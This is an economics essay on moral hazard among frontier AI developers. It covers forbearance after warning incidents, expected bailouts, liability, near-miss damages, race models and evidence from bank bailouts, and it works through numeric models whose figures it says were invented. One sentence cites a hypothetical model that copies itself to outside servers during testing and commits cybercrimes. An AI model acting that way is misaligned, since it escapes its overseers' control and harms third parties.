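A regulator that knows too little may still be right to halt a project while it learns more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a 1974 article on environmental preservation. A country that leaves a wilderness alone this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot undo the development if the wilderness turns out to be more valuable than anyone thought. Uncertainty therefore counts against the irreversible choice, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Going ahead may still be better if the benefit exceeds the value of the lost option.

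Suppose a warning incident suggests a 2% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Running the system will bring society $300 billion if it is safe, but will cause the $10 trillion catastrophe if it is dangerous. Running it immediately is worth $94 billion on average, so that seems better than banning it permanently.

But the government can also halt the system for a year while investigators examine it. The delay reduces the benefit of a safe system to $270 billion. If the investigators always recognise a dangerous system, a halt is worth about $265 billion on average. If they miss half of the dangerous systems, it is still worth about $165 billion. A halt is better than letting the system keep running as long as investigators catch at least 15% of dangerous systems and never judge a safe one dangerous.

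Now suppose $300 billion could completely repair the damage from a dangerous system. Running the system at once would be worth $288 billion, more than even a perfect investigation would be worth, so the government should leave the developer alone. Leniency towards a weak bank resembles this case. Owners who never expect to pay damages also behave as if they were in this case, because they consider only the money the halt costs them.

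A halt may not be fully reversible either. Trout observes that much of a startup's value lies in its staff, and California does not enforce the clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a developer that stood idle for a year might never recover. A halt also achieves little if a rival runs an equally dangerous system meanwhile. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that they were coming whether he took part or not. The example is therefore a much stronger argument for an authority that can halt every developer with a similar system than for one that can halt only the developer that had the incident.

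### Charity hazard

The state may also take over some of the costs of a disaster without rescuing any company. Economists call it charity hazard when people take less care because they expect state relief and pay no premium for it. Trout's 2025 paper sets two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI. The risks must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to prop up. Trout thinks the risks are large enough until someone can rule out disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks or AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. He also thinks that administrations of both American parties increasingly see the industry as critical.

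Relief of this kind includes emergency teams to contain the damage, aid to victims, and favourable loans or contracts to help the industry recover. These weaken a developer's care to different degrees. Containing a disaster reduces the harm itself, and the state can bill the developer for the work. Trout briefly examined the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 and found little charity, though the companies relied on the government's emergency services before any repayment. Aid to victims relieves a developer only if it replaces damages that the developer would have paid. If the developer has nothing left, the victims would get nothing without the aid. A favourable contract most resembles a bailout, because the money goes to the company and its owners keep it.

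Governments sometimes charge for their implicit promise, but rarely charge careless firms more. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators paid for federal indemnity based on each plant's maximum power. Trout noted in 2024 that this fee could influence how large a plant they built but not how carefully they ran it.

Trout has a stake in this subject. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the startups he lists as offering insurance for AI products, and his paper recommends that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. The company did not fund the paper, and some of his conclusions do not particularly suit an insurer, such as his view that insurance would do little about judgment-proofness at the largest developers. Charity hazard is a reason to make firms buy cover in advance, which does suit an insurer, but he also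 gives a reason to think that this hazard may be limited.

### Rescue and backlash together

That reason is the prospect of a regulatory backlash like the one the American nuclear industry faced after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout argues that anyone who expects an AI accident to provoke a similar backlash, rather than a bailout, must think charity hazard less likely, because the two are "mutually exclusive to an extent".

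If he is right, a developer confident of a bailout would also be confident of forbearance, because a developer that expects a backlash does not expect forbearance. An observer who saw such a developer cutting corners on safety could not tell which belief was the cause.

The claim has some merit. Politicians do not like to spend public money on a company the public has come to hate, and a government that considers an industry indispensable will hesitate both to let it fail and to shut it down. But a government can pay for a rescue and also tighten the rules after the same disaster. The US Congress paid for rescues in the thrift crisis and again in 2008, and tightened banking rules after each.

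A halt can even make a rescue more likely. A developer barred from selling its main product soon runs short of money, and the government may then have to pay to keep essential customers supplied or to guard the developer's models against theft. The other forms of relief that Trout describes can accompany a backlash, since an accident bad enough to enrage the public would surely bring out the emergency services too.

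Suppose a developer puts the chance of a backlash after a major accident at 60%. If rescue and backlash excluded each other, it could not put the chance of a rescue above 40%. But if it expects the government to do both, as Congress did with the banks, it can put the chance of a rescue at 60% or more too. The qualification "to an extent" therefore matters a great deal in Trout's claim that the two exclude each other. The claim is most plausible for a bailout that leaves the same owners in charge of the same activity, and least plausible for one that comes with new management or a halt.

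### Harms that a developer can pay for

One objection is that most AI harms will not be irreversible catastrophes. A model might leak customers' data, give bad medical advice or bring down a company's computers. Courts can set damages for such harms, developers can pay them, and the fear of paying still encourages care. If most harms are like this, financial deterrence matters a great deal, and so does anything that weakens it.

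Expert opinion partly supports this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the likely harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year period. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons. They gave substantial probability to middling harms, which start at a single casualty or $1 million in losses. But for 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more if companies and governments continued as usual. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to help develop weapons.

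Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Their catastrophic category also mixes harms that the prospect of paying damages can deter with harms that it cannot. The category begins at one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A developer worth $500 billion could pay $100 billion, but no company could meaningfully compensate for a million deaths.

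The objection is right about moderate harms. Liability works well for them, and customers add pressure by avoiding unreliable products. But an expected bailout can weaken that pressure only if the damages would bankrupt the developer. A rich developer would pay a $5 billion judgment itself, but a startup with a few months' cash might not survive one. An expected bailout could easily do more harm than expected forbearance in the startup's case, especially if regulators would never have halted it over an ordinary product fault.

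It would also help if precautions against moderate harms protected against catastrophes. Trout expects some overlap but thinks competition mostly rewards safety work that doesn't address catastrophes. A developer gains more customers by making its model invent fewer facts than by studying a disaster that may never happen. He cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Those reports support his argument about neglect, but they cannot show whether the companies were counting on the state.

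Compulsory insurance could strengthen financial deterrence for medium-sized harms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, but may make them less careful otherwise. For a $10 trillion harm, $20 billion of cover would pay for only 0.2%. Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot, in proportion to their own riskiness, so that developers have a reason to monitor one another.

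Friedman would normally want the responsible firm to use up its own money first. But he allows that it might be better to keep a failing developer in business if it were close to a safety breakthrough, or if its staff and technology would otherwise go to a less scrupulous competitor. Every developer would have an interest in making this safety argument for its own bailout.

### Damages for near misses

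The legal scholar Gabriel Weil addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly. According to Trout's 2024 summary, he proposes that courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation for harms correlated with uninsurable ones. A developer would then pay heavily for a near miss, since a catastrophe would cost more than it could pay.

Suppose that in a given year a near miss has a 10% chance of happening and the $10 trillion catastrophe a 0.1% chance. The $500 billion developer would leave $9.5 trillion of the catastrophe unpaid, an average of $9.5 billion a year. Because near misses are 100 times as frequent as the catastrophe, a court can restore the missing deterrence by adding $95 billion to the damages for each near miss, which the developer can afford. If they were only ten times as frequent, the court would have to add $950 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.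 The method works for this developer only if near misses are at least about 20 times as frequent as catastrophes and the same precautions prevent both.

Trout raises four objections to such awards. They would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable near misses may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without all the available information. And developers might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. He would rather have the government charge each developer a fee before every large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. A run with a 0.1% chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe would cost $10 billion in fees, and a precaution that halved the chance would save $5 billion. The developer would pay while it still has money and courts still exist.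 But the 0.1% would be hard to estimate, because there is no record of such catastrophes to work from.

An expected bailout could undo much more deterrence under either scheme. After a near miss, the government would still be solvent, and the developer's customers, employees and investors would still be alive to lobby it. They could argue, with some justice, that a $95 billion award would destroy a valuable company over a disaster that never happened. If the government then paid the award, lent the developer the money on easy terms or capped such damages by law, it would cancel the penalty meant to stand in for the catastrophe. A developer that foresaw this would be as careless as before. The same could happen with the fee if the developer expected the government to waive it in hard times.

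The advantage of Weil's scheme over restraint is that victims can sue even if the regulator chooses not to enforce the rules, so forbearance alone would not defeat it. But damages do not require a developer to stop, and one with patient investors could pay the $95 billion and immediately continue the same training run.

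## A model of a developer's safety choice, with numbers

A developer deciding whether to pay for a safety programme faces two possible losses. An authority may restrain it after a warning incident, and a court may make it pay damages after a catastrophe. The small model below puts both losses on one scale. The model and its numbers were invented for this reference to show which quantities matter and in which direction.

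### The developer's sum

This model uses the $500 billion developer and the $10 trillion catastrophe from the earlier examples. The programme would make both a warning incident and a catastrophe less likely in a given year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Cost of the programme | $5 billion |
| *Δw* | Fall in the chance of a warning incident | 10 percentage points |
| *R* | What restraint costs the owners | $60 billion |
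| *Δp* | Fall in the chance of a catastrophe | 0.5 percentage points |
| *L* | Chance that a court can collect damages after a catastrophe | 50% |
| *A* | The developer's assets, the most it can pay | $500 billion |
| *D* | Harm done by a catastrophe | $10,000 billion |
| *F* | Chance of forbearance after a warning incident | Varies |
| *B* | Chance of a bailout after a catastrophe | Varies |

A bailout here means that the state pays the damages and the owners keep their company. An authority that does not forbear always restrains. The owners care only about their average gain or loss, so the programme is worth this much to them:

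$$G=\Delta w\,(1-F)\,R+\Delta p\,(1-B)\,L\,A$$

The first product is the restraint the developer can expect to avoid, and the second is the damages it can expect to avoid. The developer buys the programme if *G* is greater than *C*.

| What the developer expects | Restraint avoided | Damages avoided | Total | Buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $6 billion | $1.25 billion | $7.25 billion | Yes |
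| Certain bailout | $6 billion | Nothing | $6 billion | Yes |
| Even chance of forbearance | $3 billion | $1.25 billion | $4.25 billion | No |
| Certain forbearance | Nothing | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | No |
| Both for certain | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Society gains *Δp* times *D*, or $50 billion, from the avoided catastrophes. This is ten times what the programme costs and far more than even an unprotected developer gains.

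The developer still buys the safety programme if it is sure of a bailout, but not if it expects an even chance of forbearance. Without a bailout, it stops buying once it puts the chance of forbearance above 37.5%. If it is sure of a bailout, that limit drops to about 17%. For example, with a 20% chance of forbearance and no bailout, the programme is worth $6.05 billion and the developer buys it. Adding a certain bailout lowers the value to $4.8 billion, which is less than the programme costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. Neither expectation alone would have changed this decision, so studying them separately would miss their combined effect.

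### When forbearance matters more

To compare the protections generally, raise each probability slightly and see how far *G* falls:

$$-\frac{\partial G}{\partial F}=\Delta w\,R\qquad\qquad-\frac{\partial G}{\partial B}=\Delta p\,L\,A$$

Forbearance weakens the incentive more, point for point, if

$$\Delta w\,R>\Delta p\,L\,A$$

With the numbers above, each extra percentage point of expected forbearance reduces the programme's value by $60 million, and each extra point of expected bailout reduces it by $12.5 million. Forbearance has the larger effect mainly because warning incidents are much more common than catastrophes. The programme prevents 20 warning incidents for every catastrophe, and forbearance would still have the larger effect as long as that number stayed above about four.

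If no court can collect damages, *L* is zero and so is the bailout term. The programme is then worth $6 billion to a developer that expects no forbearance, whatever it believes about bailouts.

The result also depends on the developer's size. With everything else unchanged, the two effects are equal for a company with $2.4 trillion to lose. This is a realistic size for a technology conglomerate, since Trout put the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions in 2025. A halt to its AI work might cost such a company a smaller share of its value than it would cost a firm that sells only AI. Expected bailouts could therefore matter more at a conglomerate than at a startup, provided the catastrophe was large enough to ruin the conglomerate.

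### When the answer changes

The rule depends on the authority learning about dangerous conduct. Suppose it sees so little that the programme lowers the chance of a visible warning incident by only one percentage point. This could easily happen if the danger arises inside the company. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers while still in testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

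The restraint term is now worth $0.6 billion and the damages term is still worth $1.25 billion, so expected bailouts have the larger effect. The two terms total $1.85 billion, so the developer would refuse the $5 billion programme whatever it expected. It would buy an equally effective programme for $1 billion if it expected no protection. Being sure of forbearance would not change that decision, but being sure of a bailout would, which is the opposite of the first result.

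Mild restraint has a similar effect. If the authority would order only a short pause that cost the owners $5 billion, the restraint term would fall to $0.5 billion. Forbearance matters more than bailout only if restraint would cost the owners more than $12.5 billion. A developer that expects token penalties already has much of the benefit of forbearance, even if the authority responds to every incident.

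The rule also compares equal changes in probability, but a developer may be much more confident of one protection than the other. If the developer is certain of a bailout and sees a 10% chance of forbearance, the bailout removes $1.25 billion of incentive and forbearance removes only $0.6 billion.

Finally, a bailout may give the owners more to lose. Cordella and Levy Yeyati described this value effect for banks. Suppose the prospect of rescue raises the company's value, so restraint would cost the owners $70 billion instead of $60 billion. If the bailout is certain, the programme is worth $7 billion, only $0.25 billion less than with no protection. If restraint cost the owners more than $72.5 billion, the bailout would make the developer more careful.

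Forbearance cancels this offset. The extra $10 billion encourages care only if an authority might take it away, so its effect falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion when the chance of forbearance is one half, and to zero when forbearance is certain. An expected bailout therefore does the least harm where regulators are strict.

### Cheaper debt and faster scaling

In the model so far, a bailout affects only how much the owners fear damages. It can also make borrowing cheaper, which changes the developer's activity level as well as its care.

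Suppose the developer owes $200 billion. Lenders think it has a 5% chance of defaulting in any year, and that a default would cost them 60% of what they lent. Their expected loss is 5% of 60%, or 3% a year, so they charge three percentage points more than they would a borrower who could not default. If they come to believe there is a 50% chance the state would repay them in full, the extra charge falls to 1.5 points, which saves the developer $3 billion a year.

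The developer can spend this money on safety or on larger training runs. Suppose it spends $100 billion a year on training and has a 1% yearly chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, and that this chance rises in proportion to training spending. Putting the whole saving into training then raises the yearly risk by 3%, from 1% to 1.03%, which adds $3 billion a year of expected harm. That is much less than the $50 billion that society loses if the developer drops the safety programme.

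The developer may prefer to borrow more. If the risk-free interest rate is 4%, the developer was paying 7%, or $14 billion a year, on $200 billion of debt. At 5.5%, the same $14 billion would cover the interest on about $255 billion. Spending the extra $55 billion on training in one year would add $55 billion of expected harm, slightly more than the loss of the programme for a year. This figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes that the larger debt does not make default more likely and that the developer can find enough chips and electricity. Even so, a bailout that hardly affects care could do considerable damage.

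Lenders who expect a bailout charge less interest even if there is no risk of a catastrophe or a lawsuit, because the company could default for ordinary commercial reasons. They would also charge less if they expected the government to repay them but wipe out the shareholders, although the owners would then still fear failure.

Lenders who expect repayment also have less reason to watch the borrower. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) examines the opposite case, in which lenders became more exposed to loss. The 2008 *Apex Oil* court decision made it harder for companies to shed certain pollution liabilities in bankruptcy, which exposed some of their creditors to the clean-up costs. Bond prices fell and loan spreads widened, so lenders evidently noticed the new risk. The decision gave creditors of firms near bankruptcy a reason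 to press for lower emissions of the pollutants it covered. An expected bailout would remove a similar reason for an AI developer's lenders to press for safety.

Forbearance may weaken lenders' supervision too. Van Tassel, in *Debt structure and environmental compliance*, models a firm that can borrow to pay for pollution control. The firm underinvests because part of the benefit from new spending would go to its existing lenders, a problem called debt overhang. The loan contracts add private oversight if public enforcement reaches a minimum level, which rises with the size of the pollution. If the same holds for AI, society could lose the lenders' oversight as well as the regulator's when forbearance takes enforcement below that minimum.

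Forbearance can also make debt cheaper. If the possibility of a halt accounted for one of the five percentage points of default risk, forbearance that was certain to come would remove that point and save the developer $1.2 billion a year. The more obvious effect of forbearance on activity is that a training run continues when an authority could have stopped it.

### Hiding incidents instead of preventing them

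The safety programme reduces restraint by preventing warning incidents, but a developer could also reduce it by hiding them. Suppose the developer can spend $1 billion on withholding logs and keeping staff quiet, which lowers the chance that the authority learns of an incident by ten percentage points. Hiding incidents then avoids as much restraint as the programme does. With no forbearance, the developer gains a net $5 billion from hiding incidents and $2.25 billion from the programme, so it hides them, and the catastrophe is as likely as it was without the programme.

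A stricter authority gives the developer more reason to avoid incidents, but it increases the incentive to conceal them by the same amount. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to encourage care by threatening restraint. The threat of damages after a catastrophe doesn't have this problem because nobody can hide a $10 trillion disaster, although a developer might still hide its part in one.

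A penalty for concealment can restore the incentive. If there is a 10% chance each year that an employee exposes the practice, and exposure costs the owners $40 billion, hiding becomes $4 billion less attractive and the developer prefers the programme again. But that penalty depends on enforcement too. If forbearance applies to it as well, the developer has three responses:

- Below a 31% chance of forbearance, it buys the programme.
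- Between 31% and 50%, it hides incidents.
- Above 50%, it does neither, because restraint is no longer likely enough to be worth avoiding.

A lenient regulator may therefore hear about more incidents than a moderately strict one. A fall in reported incidents may mean that developers have become safer or more secretive, and a rise may mean that they have stopped worrying. An expected bailout makes concealment more attractive relative to the programme, because it reduces the programme's value and leaves the value of concealment unchanged. With no forbearance, a certain bailout would leave the developer indifferent between the programme and concealment.

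Companies may also conceal their rivals' failings, because if a halt could cover a whole industry, every firm in it has a reason to keep one firm's incident quiet. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, its owner sued the manufacturer. Trout describes how damaging facts about the operator's practices and the manufacturer's quality control then began to come out. The parties abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear plant owners, who feared further public anger.

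Developers probably more often do something between prevention and concealment, spending their safety budgets on the incidents that an authority would notice. Suppose a second $5 billion programme prevents embarrassing public failures but does nothing about catastrophes. If it lowers the chance of a warning incident by 13 percentage points, it saves the owners $7.8 billion, more than the $7.25 billion they would save with the programme that society needs. The threat of restraint encourages developers to prevent catastrophes only if catastrophes and warning incidents have common causes.

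### Developers short of money

The developer in the model can always find $5 billion. A startup that loses money every year may not be able to, and the fear of running out of cash changes its decision.

Evans and Gilpatric modelled this case, in which a firm that mainly fears low profits cuts its spending on care, and Trout applied it to AI startups. They found the same pattern whether care makes accidents less frequent or less severe.

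Suppose that spending $5 billion on the safety programme raises the chance that the $500 billion developer runs out of money by 0.6 percentage points. This raises the programme's real cost by $3 billion to $8 billion, and the developer refuses it even though it expects no protection. Now suppose the developer expects a 50% chance that the state would rescue it from any failure and leave the owners in place. The real cost falls to $6.5 billion, while the programme is still worth about $6.6 billion, so the developer narrowly decides to buy it. In this case, an expected bailout makes the developer more careful. A 50% chance of forbearance would undo this effect, because the programme would then be worth at most $4.25 billion.

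Studies of industrial pollution support the idea that firms short of cash take less care. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (2018) reports that American firms had more spills in years of low cash flow and in the years that followed. Spills were not related to future cash flow, which counts against the idea that spills caused the low cash flow. In two natural experiments, where outside events changed firms' finances, spills rose after firms lost resources and fell after firms gained them.

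*Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023) followed about 350 American firms that held permits to release pollutants into public waterways and later went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, the rate at which they exceeded their permitted limits rose by 50%. After they filed, compliance returned to its level from well before the filing. This suggests that the danger is greatest while owners are still trying to avoid failure. However, the study did not include distressed firms that recovered, and they may have behaved differently.

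Distress can also change how much a firm produces. In a preliminary paper on the oil and gas industry, *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, Bellon and Boualam (2024) found that firms polluted more per unit of output as they came under financial strain, because dirtier methods are cheaper in the short term. A strained firm may also produce less, so its total pollution need not rise. Similarly, a developer in distress could cut both its testing and its training runs. A rescue might restore the testing but would also restore the training.

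These studies measure what happened when firms had more or less money, but a developer that expects a bailout next year has no extra cash to spend on testing today unless that expectation persuades investors or lenders to supply it. Pollution also happens more regularly than AI catastrophes, and a firm that breaks its pollution permit can expect someone to measure the discharge.

Evans and Gilpatric assume that a firm's profits cluster around one most likely figure, but they acknowledge that a company staking its future on a major new product might expect either great success or collapse. Several AI startups fit that description quite well. Trout notes that in such cases care may rise and fall more than once as the firm gets richer.

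The other qualification is that limited assets can make care cheaper, as the economist Randolph Beard pointed out. A judgment that bankrupts a firm can't take money the firm has already spent on precautions. But this saving is small if such a judgment is unlikely. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, it lowers the cost of the $5 billion programme by at most $50 million, which would hardly affect the decision.

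### Customers and rivals

The programme earns the developer nothing in the model, but customers may pay for a safer product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can pay for more safety training of their own before they compete for customers. The supplier has a reason to invest even if accidents damage only the businesses' reputations, because a safer model is worth more to the businesses, so the supplier can charge them more.

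The supplier may still invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. For example, if the safety programme were worth $2 billion to a developer's customers and the developer could obtain half of that through higher fees, the programme's net cost would fall to $4 billion. With a 50% chance of forbearance, the programme is worth $4.25 billion to the developer before counting the higher fees, so the developer would buy it. If forbearance were certain, the developer would still refuse the programme.

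Tsoy's model covers errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It therefore supports the claim that developers have a market incentive to do safety work that customers notice. In the model, minimum safety rules raised investment, but strict ones lowered profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

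If testing delays a release and lets competitors take business worth $4 billion, the programme's cost rises from $5 billion to $9 billion. A developer would then refuse it even if it expected neither a bailout nor forbearance, so those expectations are not the reason for its carelessness. A rule that made every developer run the same tests would remove the $4 billion disadvantage, but only if the authority enforced it against all of them.

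*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far such a race could lower safety. *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

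A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its level by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its level when the gain and the cost are equal:

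$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than one, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

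Armstrong and colleagues did not discuss state protections, but their model can include them. A bailout can keep a failing competitor in the race, and a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. But a bailout can also make defeat less painful, which lowers enmity (*e*). On balance, it makes the race safer only if *e* falls below two thirds. That is possible if the teams mainly fear losing money, but unlikely if each believes that its rivals would misuse the technology.

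An authority could change the outcome more directly by requiring every team to take full precautions. Each team would keep the same one-in-*n* chance of winning as before. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach agreements to escape the race, and an enforced rule would have the same effect without relying on trust. Forbearance would return the teams to the dangerous outcome. If the authority exempted only one favoured team, that team could win more often by cutting its precautions, and the others would have good reason to demand the same exemption.

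In the model's example with two teams and *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. Close rivals who know that they are close have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. The model assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, revises the conclusion for races in which luck also matters. In those races, publishing everyone's capability is often safer than letting each team know only its own, because teams that discover a large gap between them compete less.

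Emery and colleagues also allow the losing team's system to cause a disaster, which the original model rules out. Each team then relies partly on the others' precautions and takes fewer of its own. Forbearance towards a developer in second place is therefore more dangerous than it looks, because that developer's system can do harm without winning the race.

### Founders who share the danger

The model also leaves out the harm a global catastrophe would do to the developer's own people. If they value avoiding that harm at *K*, the programme is worth an extra *Δp* times *K* to them, whatever they expect from the state.

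This motive has to be very strong to replace the threat of restraint. With an even chance of forbearance, the developer buys the programme only if *K* is at least $150 billion. If it is sure of both protections, *K* must be at least $1 trillion. Ten founders who each valued their own survival at $10 billion would add only $0.5 billion to the programme's value. But if they cared about everyone else's losses as much as their own, *K* would be the full $10 trillion, and they would buy the programme whatever protection they expected, so there would be no moral hazard.

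Some developers' leaders do appear to take the danger seriously. Trout cites a 2023 statement in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Yet people who believe this still race. The model by Armstrong and colleagues offers an explanation, because its teams count a disaster as the worst possible outcome and cut their precautions anyway. A founder who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster can accept a considerable risk to win, even if his own life is at stake.

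Other founders may underestimate the risk. Trout notes that startup founders tend to be unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and that venture capital rewards those who pursue very large gains. He also describes a version of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates their dangers. Catastrophes are too rare to correct this mistake as quickly as frequent accidents would.

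Suppose a founder cares fully about everyone's losses but thinks the programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only a twentieth of the true amount. He then values the avoided harm at $2.5 billion, and if he is certain of forbearance, he refuses to buy the programme. If he expects restraint after every warning incident, the programme is worth about $8.6 billion to him and he buys it, although he still thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely. Expected restraint changes his choice only if he also believes warning incidents are likely. A founder who is confident that his systems will never cause a visible failure has no reason to fear restraint, so an authority would have to halt his work directly.

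## What studies of banks have measured

Most measurements of how firms respond to expected protection also come from banking, because banks get into trouble fairly often, supervisors keep detailed records on them, and governments have protected some more than others. But nobody can observe what a bank expects. Comparing rescued banks with the rest does not show how expected protection changes their behavior, because every rescued bank was in trouble, and trouble can come from bad luck as well as recklessness. Researchers therefore have to find differences in protection that the banks did not cause.

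### Expecting a rescue

Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, used records from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, on 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. On average, 8% of the banks were in distress each year, meaning they could not survive without help. Three quarters of the distressed banks received new capital, and the rest disappeared in rescue mergers.

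Using only distressed banks, Dam and Koetter first estimated what made a capital injection more likely than a merger. Some of the causes were political. For example, injections were about 5.5 percentage points less likely in a year with a state election, and more likely in states where distressed banks had usually received one the year before. Dam and Koetter then calculated how likely each bank, including the healthy ones, was to be rescued if it got into trouble, and tested whether banks with a higher chance of rescue got into trouble more often.

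Banks with a higher chance of rescue were more likely to become distressed. The average bank had a 64% chance of rescue. Dam and Koetter compared a bank one standard deviation (a measure of how widely banks differ) below that average with a bank one standard deviation above it. The first had a 38% chance of rescue and a 6.2% yearly probability of distress, while the second had an 89% chance of rescue and a 9.9% probability of distress. Each extra ten percentage points of expected rescue therefore added about 0.7 points to the yearly probability of distress. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), the published version of their study, reports a somewhat smaller rise in that probability, from 6.6% to 9.4%.

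Dam and Koetter counted a bank as distressed only if it received capital or went through a rescue merger, so a region with a generous rescue fund might record more distress even if its banks were no riskier. They partly address this weakness by testing other measures of risk. Over the same range of expectations, the share of a bank's loans in danger of default rose by about 2.8 percentage points, from an average of roughly 10%. Core capital ratios did not change significantly.

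The rescue money in the study of German banks came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, and the study left out government bailouts. The banks evidently took more risk even when fellow banks would pay. Frontier developers might likewise take more risk under Friedman's proposal to make them cover one another's unpaid damages, if they expected their rivals to pay.

In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) studied Germany's savings banks, which had government guarantees until a lawsuit led to their removal in 2001. Using data from 1996 to 2006, they found that the savings banks took less risk after losing the guarantees. In their working paper, they also found that the yields investors demanded on bonds from a control group of banks did not change, so a general shift in the bond market is an unlikely explanation.

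The removal of these guarantees provides the cleanest evidence on bailouts, because the banks did not choose when to lose their protection. But the guarantees were formal and public, whereas an AI developer can only guess whether the state would rescue it. A state would find it much harder to change that expectation than to withdraw a formal guarantee.

Kim (2013), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, tried to estimate how likely banks think a bailout is. In Kim's model, a bank decides how much to lend, how much to put into safe bonds and how much to borrow, and it believes that the government would rescue it from bankruptcy with a fixed probability. Kim searched for the probability, along with eight other unknown quantities, that made simulated banks most resemble American banks between 1994 and 2007. The estimates were 52% for all banks, 36% for small ones and 76% for large ones.

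With the probability of a bailout fixed at zero, Kim's model fitted the data only if troubled banks could sell their loans at almost full price, which earlier research contradicts. The model also predicted that rescue money would average 4.2% of a bank's assets. In the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the American rescue of 2008, the Treasury put capital into 736 institutions, and the average was 4.4%. Kim had not used the TARP figures to build the model.

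Even so, the percentages depend on the model being right. If large banks take more risk for a reason the model omits, the difference will appear in the estimates as a stronger belief in rescue. Kim also counts mergers arranged by regulators as bailouts, whereas Dam and Koetter treat them as an alternative to bailouts. The 52% and the 64% therefore measure different things, and their similarity is little evidence that the two studies agree.

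### Banks in distress

If an expected rescue encourages gambling, banks close to failure should gamble most, because their owners have least to lose. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, tested this on American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that included financial crises but had different regulations. They found that distressed banks instead reduced their leverage, relying less on borrowed money, and that observable measures of their riskiness fell.

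This is a serious objection to the simple story that distressed banks gamble, but it is compatible with the other results. In Kim's simulations, banks also cut their risks as bankruptcy approaches, and those that strongly expect a rescue cut them less. A distressed bank can therefore be safer than it was last year and still riskier than it would be if it expected no help. The finding by Ben-David and colleagues shows that other pressures outweigh moral hazard in the average distressed bank, not that an expected rescue has no effect.

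Regulators may supply some of that pressure. Ben-David and colleagues list regulation among the limits on moral hazard, along with charter value and managers' own incentives. If examiners forced the banks to cut their risks, the result is evidence that regulation restrains risk-taking.

Observable measures can also miss risk. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura compared banks that the government approved for TARP money with banks that it turned down. The approved banks moved into riskier loans and securities, but mostly within categories that the capital rules treated alike. Their capital ratios improved while their risk of default rose.

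Duchin and Sosyura used banks' political connections to separate the effect of being approved for government aid from the reasons banks were approved, since the government did not choose them at random. Even if that worked, the study measures what banks did after the state had agreed to help. Those banks may have taken more risk because they expected more help, or because they had new money to invest.

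### Expecting leniency

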